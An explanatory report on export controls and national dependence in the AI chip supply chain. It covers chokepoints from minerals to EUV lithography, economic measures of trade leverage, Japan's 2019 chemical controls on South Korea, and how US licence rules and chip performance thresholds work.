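# Export controls and national dependence in the AI chip supply chain

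## How an AI chip is made and which countries supply each step

An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. AI companies run thousands of them in data centres to train new systems and answer users' requests. No country makes the most advanced accelerators alone. The designs come mostly from the United States, the most precise manufacturing machines from the Netherlands, many of the chemicals from Japan, the processors from Taiwan, most of the memory from South Korea and several of the metals from China. A government can forbid suppliers in its country to sell to particular buyers abroad. The United States and China have each restricted sales to the other in this way, and their diplomats now regularly discuss the supply of AI chips.

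### From ore to data centre

Chip production combines the output of a group of industries in the factory. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites estimates of more than a thousand process steps and, for some chips, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. The process is still easiest to explain by following the material, starting with what comes out of the ground.

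Miners extract copper, tungsten, cobalt and other ores, along with quartz, from which silicon is made. Chile, Congo and Peru mine the most copper, Congo also mines the most cobalt, and China produces most of the world's tungsten. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separates the minerals used in chips, such as silicon, tungsten and gallium, from those used in data centres and their power supply, such as copper, graphite and the rare earths (a group of metals used in strong magnets).

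Refiners then turn ore into usable metal. China is the leading refiner of every mineral whose refining Akimitsu measures, including cobalt, even though it has almost no cobalt ore. Nobody mines gallium, which chipmakers use in compounds for power, optical and radar chips. Plants that process aluminium ore can recover small amounts of it, and almost all the plants that do so are Chinese. A separate industry, led by Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products, supplies the very pure gases that chip factories use.

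Chips are printed on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. Wafer makers heat purified silicon, cool it into a single cylindrical crystal, then slice the cylinder and polish the slices. They add tiny amounts of elements such as boron or phosphorus to adjust how well the wafer conducts electricity, according to *Understanding the semiconductor value chain* from the OECD, a policy research body whose members are mostly rich countries. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu Chemical and SUMCO, are major wafer suppliers. Japanese firms are also important suppliers of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print on wafers. Marciniak points out that a shortage of even an inexpensive chemical like this may delay production at a whole factory, because any replacement must meet extreme purity standards and then pass lengthy customer tests.

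To design a chip, engineers start from a specification and a library of ready-made circuit blocks. They use electronic design automation (EDA) software to arrange billions of transistors, the switches that do the computing, into a layout that a factory can print. The main suppliers of this software are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, part of a German group. Britain's Arm licenses many of the circuit blocks. Nvidia is the leading designer of AI chips, and AMD is its main rival. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design AI chips for their own data centres, as do Huawei and Alibaba in China. Most designers are "fabless", meaning that they own no chip factory.

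A lithography machine projects one layer of the chip's layout onto the coated wafer. Other machines etch that pattern, deposit new material, clean the wafer and inspect it, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of machines that print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require; older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the leading makers of the other equipment. One kind of machine cannot do the work of another, so a factory without suitable etching tools cannot make chips even if its lithography is excellent.

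In fabrication, a plant uses chemicals to build processors on wafers according to the designer's layout. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the clear leader and does this under contract for many of the fabless designers. Samsung in South Korea also makes leading-edge processors, Intel is trying to win more outside customers, and China's SMIC makes mainly older generations of chips, with some advanced production. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the contract chipmaking market above 78 per cent. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and his book is partly an appeal to investors, but Taiwan's lead is not in serious doubt. Entering the market is difficult because a leading plant costs tens of billions of dollars and, as Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, its engineers also need hard-to-copy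 know-how to get enough working chips out of each wafer.

A processor's speed is limited by how quickly data reaches it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) delivers data faster because its memory chips are stacked and placed right beside the processor. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply essentially all HBM.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, the accelerator, with very dense wiring between them. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process it calls CoWoS. Japanese companies such as Ibiden supply the base that the parts sit on. Packaging used to be a cheap final step, but it now affects the accelerator's speed and power use, and a packaging failure can waste several expensive components.

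Server makers mount the accelerators on boards and install the boards in racks with networking, power and cooling equipment. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, while Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Supermicro sell servers under their own names. Carpinelli and colleagues find this part of the chain the hardest to trace, because a rack contains thousands of components and assembly takes place in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico.

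A data centre supplies racks of accelerators with electricity, and its owner uses the computing power or rents it to customers by the hour. A company that owns no accelerators can therefore still use them if a provider will rent them to it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the world's cloud market. Most estimates place roughly half of data-centre capacity in the United States and much of the rest in China, where Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are among the main providers.

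American chip designers depend on Taiwanese factories, which need machines, chemicals and wafers from the United States, Europe and Japan. ASML buys its optics and lasers from specialist suppliers. A primer for policymakers by the think tank interface concludes that any of these countries could disrupt production through export controls. China has large capacity in older kinds of chips and in electronics assembly. Its equipment industry is growing fast, though Marciniak judges that it remains constrained at several advanced steps.

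### Chokepoints, firms and countries

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one country or a close coalition controls, and for which buyers have no adequate substitute in the short term. EUV lithography is the clearest example, because only ASML sells EUV machines. Copper mining is not a chokepoint, because a buyer that Chile turned away could buy from Peru or Congo. How long the "short term" lasts depends on the size of the buyer's stocks, the time it takes to test a new supplier's product, the cost of switching and the years needed to build a plant.

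Chip fabrication is more concentrated by country than by firm. The OECD found that the ten largest manufacturers hold only about half of the world's capacity for chips of all kinds, while five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) hold nearly 90 per cent. For a buyer worried about export controls rather than prices, the number of governments matters more than the number of firms, because a single order can bind every firm in a country. The capacity still open to that buyer may also be unsuitable because, as the OECD notes, a plant set up for power chips cannot produce advanced processors or memory.

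### Export controls and licences

An export control is a legal rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Officials can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions, and they often publish a policy on how they will decide. A control amounts to a ban only if the policy is to refuse every application. Many controlled goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses.

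The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes most of the rules and issues the licences. Its January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sets conditions for selling certain chips to China. Among other conditions, production for China must not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American customers, the recipient must show adequate security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States must verify the chip's performance. Licence requirements can also depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. Under a November 2026 rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it supplies large amounts of computing to companies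 headquartered in China.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has the equivalent role. It often acts jointly with the customs administration or, on technology exports, with the Ministry of Science and Technology. Chinese law prohibits the export of some technologies and requires a licence for others. An October 2026 proposal would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require licences for 26, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

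MOFCOM also sets different terms for different customers. Its 2024 order says exporters may not, in principle, send dual-use gallium, germanium or antimony to the United States, but the ministry has suspended that clause until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organisation in Washington, points out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that the general licensing requirements still apply and that the ban on sales to American military users remains in force. An American chipmaker can therefore buy Chinese gallium for now, but only while MOFCOM keeps issuing the licences.

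### Why governments control this chain

The case for controlling accelerators starts with their military use. Armed forces can use AI to sort intelligence, steer drones and look for weaknesses in an enemy's computer networks, running it on the same chips that a bank or a hospital would buy. US rules therefore tie controls on advanced chips to the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, attributes this link to the chips' potential to aid military services. Chinese regulators evidently see military value in AI as well. In October they proposed keeping certain technologies in the country, including, in Akin's summary, high-performance AI agents for defence and core government systems, and AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking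 defence systems.

The economic stakes are large too. Carpinelli and colleagues report that American investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. This investment added much less to US output than those growth rates suggest, because so much of the hardware was imported. But they calculate that the services sold from the new data centres could soon add about as much to output as the spending on them has. On that estimate, a country that lost its supply of accelerators would also lose the income from the services that run on them.

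Governments put so much effort into controlling chips, rather than research or trained models, partly because papers and models can travel as files. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024, as Akimitsu recounts, that computing power is unusually easy to govern because outsiders can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rely on the same features to propose an international halt to the most dangerous AI development. They say frontier work takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but they also attribute progress in AI to better algorithms, which hardware controls do not directly affect.

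The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes its mission as advancing "national security, foreign policy, and economic objectives" and promoting America's lead in strategic technology. When it announced the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) said that the United States wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commerce, but also to keep sensitive technology from uses that threaten national security. These aims conflict because the first requires selling more chips abroad and the second requires selling fewer.

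Chinese officials present their own controls as orderly and defensive. MOFCOM called its October 2026 measures "precise and limited". In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, said the mineral controls safeguard national security and help prevent greater international instability. Experts in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) spoke of protecting strategic resources. Both are state newspapers, so their choice of experts probably stays close to the official view. The Chinese government is much blunter about the American controls. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to suppress China's high-tech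 industries.

Both governments also have motives other than security. The condition that sales to China must not use up factory capacity protects supply for American customers, an economic interest that BIS's mission openly allows for. Many observers saw China's 2024 ban on gallium and germanium as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America. The suspension of that ban and the tariff truce between the two countries now expire within weeks of each other, which suggests that MOFCOM also values the ban as a bargaining tool.

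## How concentrated supply becomes leverage, and how to measure it

Leverage is the ability to make another state or firm accept terms it would otherwise refuse by threatening to withhold something it needs. China's gallium ban gives it leverage only if American buyers would rather see their government make a concession than go without the metal. Economists have argued about where leverage comes from since the 1940s, but most attempts to measure it are recent.

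### Dependence as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had used trade to gain power over its smaller neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) recounts his central argument that both sides gain from trade, but rarely equally, and that the side that would lose less if trade stopped can make demands on the other.

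Hirschman described two ways in which trade makes a state stronger. The "supply effect" comes from importing goods that the state would need in a war. The economist Barry Eichengreen, writing for interest.co.nz, sees the same motive today in governments that seek self-sufficiency in semiconductors, stockpile rare earths and shift trade towards reliable partners. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival is trying to deny it the supply effect. The "influence effect" arises when a trading partner relies on the trade and fears losing it. This influence depends on the threat of stopping, so a state that wants it has to keep selling. Once a seller has cut off a buyer, it can bargain only by offering to resume sales. American governments have gone back and forth between denying accelerators to rivals and keeping rivals dependent on them.

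Hirschman also measured each small country's exposure. He squared the share of its trade that went to each partner, added the squares and took the square root. Later economists dropped the root and applied the sum to firms' market shares, and it became the standard measure of market concentration.

Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries, while the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. Payments, data and goods often pass through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can use it in two ways. As Akimitsu summarises them, the "chokepoint effect" comes from denying adversaries access to the hub, and the "panopticon effect" from gathering information on what flows through it. SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, has been used in both ways. The US Treasury used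 its records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and Western governments later had it disconnect Iranian and Russian banks. Export licensing also has a small panopticon effect. An exporter must tell BIS or MOFCOM who is buying, how much and for what use, so the agency learns about foreign industry even when it approves the sale. Farrell and Newman have since argued, in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy*, that other states now use the methods the United States pioneered against it.

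A state can also strengthen a threat by including several goods in it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a dominant state that responds to defiance in any one economic relationship by cutting the target off from all of them. Their example is a combined threat to suspend access to the dollar system and block semiconductors. They argue that an input is useful for such threats if many buyers use it, it adds a lot of value for them and its substitutes are poor.

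### False chokepoints

Most dependence on foreign suppliers gives those suppliers' governments very little leverage. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, sets three conditions for a true chokepoint. A country or coalition must dominate the market, leave buyers no short-term substitute, and be able to hurt the target badly while doing little harm to itself.

Dominance here means a near-monopoly. In the markets that Washington and Beijing exploit most often, the controlling country usually holds about 90 per cent of the market. By contrast, the United States is the world's largest importer but buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell to almost everyone else. Fishman thinks this is why American tariffs have often failed as a threat. Brazil and China both lost sales in the United States in 2025 and still set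 records for total exports.

Medical masks met the first condition but not the second. In January 2020 the United States imported about three quarters of its masks from China, and American factories covered less than a tenth of demand. When China kept its masks at home, American shelves emptied. But masks are simple to make, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

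The third condition explains why the United States has less leverage over Canada than one would expect from the trade figures. Canada sends more than 75 per cent of its exports to the United States and cannot quickly redirect its pipelines. But American refineries and car plants need Canadian supplies, and the Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods from its 25 per cent tariff soon after imposing it. The rare earth trade is much more lopsided. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30 per cent of the supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. That estimate looks too high to take literally, but even one per cent of it would exceed China's export earnings.

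Accelerators and chipmaking machines fit the third condition less well. They are expensive, so blocking their export costs a government's own firms billions of dollars in sales.

### Concentration by layer

Akimitsu compares layers of the chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is derived from Hirschman's measure. He squares each supplier's percentage share of a market and adds the squares. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000 (100 squared), and one with two equal suppliers scores 5,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

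| Layer | Shares by | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | firm | 19% (top firm) | about 1,150 |
| Copper mining | country | 23% (Chile) | 1,206 |
| Cloud computing | firm | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | firm | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | firm | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 |
| Cobalt refining | country | 79% (China) | 6,241 |
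| Silicon metal | country | 87% (China) | 7,590 |
| Advanced packaging | firm | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | country | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Graphite processing | country | 93% (China) | 8,649 |
| Gallium production | country | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | firm | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Scores are low near the user and high near the raw materials and machines, and this pattern is clear enough to hold even if the individual figures contain a good deal of error, as they probably do. They come from a single-author working paper published in August 2026, whose sources range from official mineral statistics to market trackers. The score for model usage is based on one website, OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to different models. The scores for packaging and for processing rare earths and graphite are the leading share squared (90 times 90 is 8,100),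 so they add no information beyond that share.

Some layers have a leading share but no index. Akimitsu puts one firm's share of accelerators at 86 per cent, consistent with Fishman's figure of more than 85 per cent for Nvidia. Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge chip fabrication at 92 per cent, but this figure comes from a 2021 report and seems to describe factories in 2019. TSMC has since begun making advanced processors in Arizona. A current figure for the same market is hard to find. Tung's figure of 78 per cent for Taiwan is recent, but it covers all contract chipmaking.

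The table also mixes firm-level and country-level figures, and the country-level figures are the relevant ones for export controls. Akimitsu's score of 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory implies that the two smaller suppliers each have a little over a fifth of the market. Counting by country would raise the index to roughly 6,600, since SK hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. The gap is far wider for leading AI models, where the index is around 490 by developer but above 5,500 by nationality, because nearly all of the developers are American or Chinese.

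The HHI does not account for how easily buyers can substitute other suppliers. In early 2020, three quarters of American masks came from China, so the index for masks was at least 5,600, well above the firm-level score for high-bandwidth memory. Yet American factories replaced the masks within a year, and nobody expects a new memory maker to appear that fast.

### Why a cheap input can stop production

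Gallium makes up a negligible part of the cost of a chip, but Akimitsu uses a standard result from economics to show that this only partly limits the importance of China's hold on it. Let C be the cost of making one unit of a product, p the price of an input and x the amount of the input in each unit. The input's share of the cost is px/C. If p rises by one per cent, C rises by px/C per cent.

If an input accounts for 0.01 per cent of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price would make the chip only about 0.09 per cent more expensive. But a chipmaker that cannot get the input cannot make the chip. So the danger from such an input is losing the supply. This helps explain why governments use licences on such materials rather than export taxes, which would raise little money and put little pressure on anyone.

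An input that costs very little is also cheap to stockpile as a defence against supply cuts, provided that it keeps. Metals keep well, but photoresists degrade in storage.

### Power as the loss from exclusion

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) proposes a measure of a state's power over a firm that takes substitution into account. In its model, a dominant state makes a demand of a firm, which could be a payment, a restriction on trade with a third country or a political concession. If the firm complies, it bears the cost of the demand but keeps access to all its inputs. If it refuses, it loses every input the state controls and has to rearrange its production around whatever is left. The firm will comply as long as the demand costs it less than exclusion would. The state's power is therefore the firm's loss from exclusion, calculated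 as the logarithm of its profits with full access minus the logarithm of its profits without the state's inputs.

The core of the calculation is a single term. Suppose a country buys some input from several foreign suppliers, and a hostile state withholds a share w of those purchases. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's; a low value means poor substitutes. The price of the basket of foreign inputs then rises by the factor

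(1/(1 − w))^(1/(s − 1))

"Price" here means what the buyer has to spend to get the same use out of the basket. It goes up even if no remaining supplier charges more, because the products still available suit the buyer less well.

| Share withheld (w) | Price factor, good substitutes (s = 6) | Price factor, poor substitutes (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 6.7 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 20 |
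| 99% | 2.51 | 100 |

Both columns climb fastest at the bottom because the factor depends on 1 − w, the share that the buyer can still get. A fall in the dominant state's control from 95 to 85 per cent triples that share, from 5 to 15 per cent. A further fall to 50 per cent multiplies it by only 3.3. Clayton and colleagues measure power in logarithms, so the ten-point fall reduces the dominant state's power almost as much as the thirty-five-point fall. A supplier with a tenth of the market can therefore take away much of a near-monopolist's power without becoming a serious rival to it.

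Their main example is Russia, which built its own payment systems and connected to Chinese ones after Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues calculate that the share of Russia's imported financial services controlled by the United States and its allies fell from 94 to 84 per cent before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia. They think this contributed to the muted effect of the sanctions that followed. That seems plausible, though Russia's oil and gas income must have helped too.

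The choice of the elasticity s matters as much as the share. Clayton and colleagues follow earlier studies in using 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, and note that such elasticities are notoriously hard to estimate. At 95 per cent control, an elasticity of 6 gives a price factor of 1.8, while 1.78 gives about 47. This difference is a large part of why they find that finance is an important source of American power, while almost all of China's power comes from manufactured goods.

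Domestic suppliers reduce the harm from a cutoff. In the full measure, buyers can switch from foreign to domestic products, though these replace the foreign basket less easily than foreign products replace each other (for goods, the elasticity is 3 instead of 6). With these values, if a country spends 30 per cent of its goods budget abroad, a state that withheld half of the foreign part would raise the price of the whole budget by about 4 per cent. Withholding 85 per cent would raise it by 9 per cent, and 95 per cent by 12. The effect is still disproportionate, but far less so than for the price of the foreign basket alone. A near-monopoly over foreign supply is therefore most dangerous to countries that make little of the product themselves.

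### Insurance and restraint

Governments that expect coercion can prepare by subsidising a domestic supplier or limiting purchases from the dominant state, which Clayton and colleagues call anti-coercion policy. Private firms would probably do too little of this on their own. Akimitsu points out that the dominant producer could ruin a new refinery by cutting prices, and that no firm takes into account how the rest of the country benefits from having an alternative.

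Governments, however, may do too much to protect themselves. In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, the dominant state makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and captures the entire gain from trade, so each target ends up only as well off as if it had refused. A target's government can therefore help its country only by improving its position in the event of a refusal, which it does by building up the home supplier and keeping the foreign product out altogether. When every country does this, the shared market breaks up completely, and all of them are poorer than they would have been without coercion. Clayton and colleagues describe this result as stark. In their more general model, governments still shift from foreign to home supply, but they do not necessarily shut the foreign product out completely.

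The waste comes from economies of scale. When one country leaves a shared system, the system becomes less valuable to those who stay, and the departing government has no reason to consider their loss. More countries then leave, which the economists call a "fragmentation doom loop". They are writing mainly about payment systems, but chip factories have similar economics, since each additional subsidised plant leaves the others with fewer chips to spread their enormous fixed costs across.

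A cheaper approach is to diversify only at the chokepoints, and only by a little. Fishman concludes that for rare earths, the United States needs enough supply from elsewhere to break China's monopoly, and the capacity to expand that supply quickly, but does not need to replace China. However, Clayton and colleagues assume that the target is a small economy, which can buy what it needs from the remaining suppliers without driving up their prices. This is reasonable for a medium-sized country looking for a bank, but much less so if China stops selling a metal to all of its rivals at once, or if a buyer as large as China loses its main source of accelerators. A supplier with a tenth of the market cannot serve everyone who then turns to it, at least until it has built more plants.

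Anti-coercion policy also gives the dominant state a reason to hold back. In the basic model, a state known to take everything it can ends up with nothing, because its partners have already banned its product. Clayton and colleagues show that the state does better if it can commit to taking only a small fraction of what its partners gain. The partners then discourage use of the product somewhat but don't ban it, and both sides are better off. On this view, bodies such as the World Trade Organization served American power by making American restraint credible.

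It is hard for a state to make its restraint believable. Fishman observes that every American president this century has imposed sanctions at about twice the rate of his predecessor, whatever officials said about overuse, and he wants Congress to put some sectors off limits. The argument for restraint also applies only to a state that wants payments or concessions. If a control is meant to keep a rival militarily weak, promising to sell defeats the purpose.

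### What the estimates leave out

Clayton and colleagues' estimates are for the medium run. They assume firms have time to find new suppliers but not to build new industries, so they don't cover the first weeks of a shortage or the recovery a decade later. The data are from 2019, before the main American chip controls. The calculation has only two categories, finance and everything else, so it groups gallium and EUV machines with all other nonfinancial goods and services. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide Chinese control of rare earths.

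The broad categories create a deeper problem for chip inputs. The main estimates use a simplified formula in which an input's importance depends on how much buyers spend on it. But as Akimitsu points out, a chipmaker may spend almost nothing on an input and still be unable to work without it. The fuller formula can account for this by assuming that inputs are poor substitutes for one another, but someone would first have to measure how poor, input by input. The price factor therefore helps explain why near-monopoly matters, but the published country scores provide little information about chips.

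*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) instead defines power as the gap between two countries' losses when trade between them breaks, which is close to Fishman's third condition. The paper uses a table of world trade in 2022, covering eighty economies and fifty industries, to simulate cutting almost all trade between each of the 3,160 possible pairs of countries. In the simulation, prices stay fixed, as they might in the first weeks after a break. Buyers turn to their existing suppliers for the missing goods but can't replace all of them, and factories that lack one input make less even if they have plenty of the others.

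In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other. The United States is the stronger side in all 79 of its pairs, and China is the stronger side in all of its pairs except the one with the United States. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one per cent or less. Differences in economic size explain most of this imbalance, since the same lost dollars are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. The trade balance explains almost none of it, so the American deficit with China does not make the United States the weaker side.

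This result is compatible with China's success in using rare earths against the United States. The simulations cut all trade between two countries, while a government that controls exports can choose the few goods that hurt the other side most and its own side least. With only fifty industries, the simulations can't isolate those goods.

### Japan's controls on South Korea in 2019

Japan used a position of this kind in 2019. On 1 July its trade ministry announced that exporters would soon need a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: photoresists, which are essential for printing chips; hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans them; and fluorinated polyimide, which goes mainly into flexible screens. Approval could take up to 90 days. The ministry cited weaknesses in South Korea's own export controls, but most observers saw the move as retaliation for South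 Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

According to the Korea International Trade Association, South Korea bought 94 per cent of its imported fluorinated polyimide, 92 per cent of its imported photoresists and 44 per cent of its imported hydrogen fluoride from Japan in the first five months of 2019. These purchases totalled only about $144 million, while South Korea's chip exports were worth about $127 billion in 2018. This is the situation Akimitsu describes, in which losing inexpensive imports could halt production. Press reports at the time said chipmakers had enough of the materials in stock to last one to three months.

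Japanese customs recorded no hydrogen fluoride shipments to South Korea in August 2019, and by value South Korea's imports of the chemical from Japan were about 86 per cent lower in 2020 than in 2018. But Japan approved a first shipment of photoresists in early August and continued to approve more shipments after that.

Chip production held up, and neither Samsung nor SK hynix reported stopping a production line for lack of chemicals. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but the decline had begun in late 2018, when memory prices slumped.

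Substitutes for hydrogen fluoride arrived quickly. The screen maker LG Display had switched to Korean-made supplies by the autumn of 2019, and SK Materials began mass-producing very pure hydrogen fluoride gas for chipmaking in June 2020. For photoresists, Samsung turned to a Belgian joint venture, but the Japanese firm JSR partly owned it. Japan still supplied roughly four fifths of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2021.

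The theory does reasonably well here, but the test is weak. With the elasticity for goods, the price factor is about 1.12 for a 44 per cent share and 1.66 for a 92 per cent share, and South Korean buyers did escape most easily where Japan's share was lower. But import shares overstate how easy escape should have been, because Japanese firms controlled much more of the supply of the purest hydrogen fluoride than of the ordinary kind. Korean engineers managed in a year what many in the industry had expected to take several. Japan never carried out its threat on photoresists, where its position was strongest, so nobody knows how long the factories would have lasted without them.

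The controls had little visible success as coercion, and the court rulings stood. The South Korean government began a programme to secure supplies of 100 materials, parts and machines, although Japan had singled out only three. Clayton and colleagues would expect this sort of broad insurance. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed that a Korean foundation pay the compensation. The change of president probably did more to bring about that offer than the controls did. By then, Japanese makers of hydrogen fluoride had lost much of their Korean business.

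## The legal tools that extend control beyond a country's borders

Japan's 2019 controls applied only to chemicals leaving Japan, so Samsung could buy from a plant in Belgium. The United States tries to prevent this kind of workaround by claiming authority over goods that foreign companies make in foreign factories, and China has written similar rules. When foreign firms comply, a government can withhold far more of the world's supply than its own country produces.

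### How an exporter finds out whether it needs a licence

BIS sets out the American controls in the Export Administration Regulations. An exporter first has to work out whether the regulations cover the item. They cover everything inside the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, and foreign-made goods with certain links to American parts or technology.

The exporter then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, which sorts goods by their technical properties. AI chips for data centres have the code 3A090, and the codes for chipmaking equipment start with 3B. Goods that are not on the list can usually be exported without a licence, unless the buyer or the intended use is restricted.

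BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) requires exporters to get a licence to send listed AI chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to a wider group that includes much of the Middle East and Central Asia. BIS added the wider group to make the controls harder to get around.

Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in an embargoed country, regardless of the delivery address. A Chinese company's data centre in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 folded this requirement into a new worldwide one, but four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the headquarters requirement still applied, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing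 Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Hamamoto (2026), in *Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained*, a guide from a Japanese compliance-software company, found the worldwide wording still in the regulations in October 2026, so an exporter who read only the regulations would be misled about which licence requirements BIS enforces.

BIS can also restrict sales to particular buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive specified goods without a licence. For many of them, the licence requirement applies to everything the regulations cover, including goods that are not on the Commerce Control List. A September 2025 rule would apply the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations, but BIS has suspended it.

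Finally, the exporter has to consider the intended use. Even an ordinary spare part needs a licence if the exporter knows it is going to a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. American citizens and companies also need permission to support such production in China, even if none of the goods involved are American.

"Knowing" includes having reason to know. BIS publishes a list of warning signs, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight. In one, a factory that makes only older chips orders a machine designed for advanced ones. In another, a new customer has the same senior engineers as a company on the Entity List. An exporter that sees a warning sign must resolve the doubt it raises before shipping.

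If the exporter needs a licence, its chances of getting one depend on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can justify an exception. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application with no stated presumption either way. In January 2026 BIS moved some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial if a seller ships the same chips to China directly from Taiwan, or sends them to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia.

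### Measuring a chip against the threshold

The main test for an AI chip is its total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations in their data sheets. The exporter therefore multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Many chips can skip zeros to run faster, but the exporter must use the speed without this shortcut.

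BIS gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 600 × 8 = 4,800, which is the main threshold.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one controlled chip into several small ones that each fall below the threshold. The table shows both measures, calculated from published specifications, for Nvidia's H100 and for the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

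| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Processor area (mm²) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |

The H100 has more than three times the threshold TPP. The H20 also falls below the two lower thresholds for data-centre chips. One starts at a TPP of 2,400, which is 32 more than the H20 has. The other starts at a TPP of 1,600 but requires a density of at least 3.2, which the H20 does not reach. Nvidia evidently designed the H20 to stay just under the thresholds.

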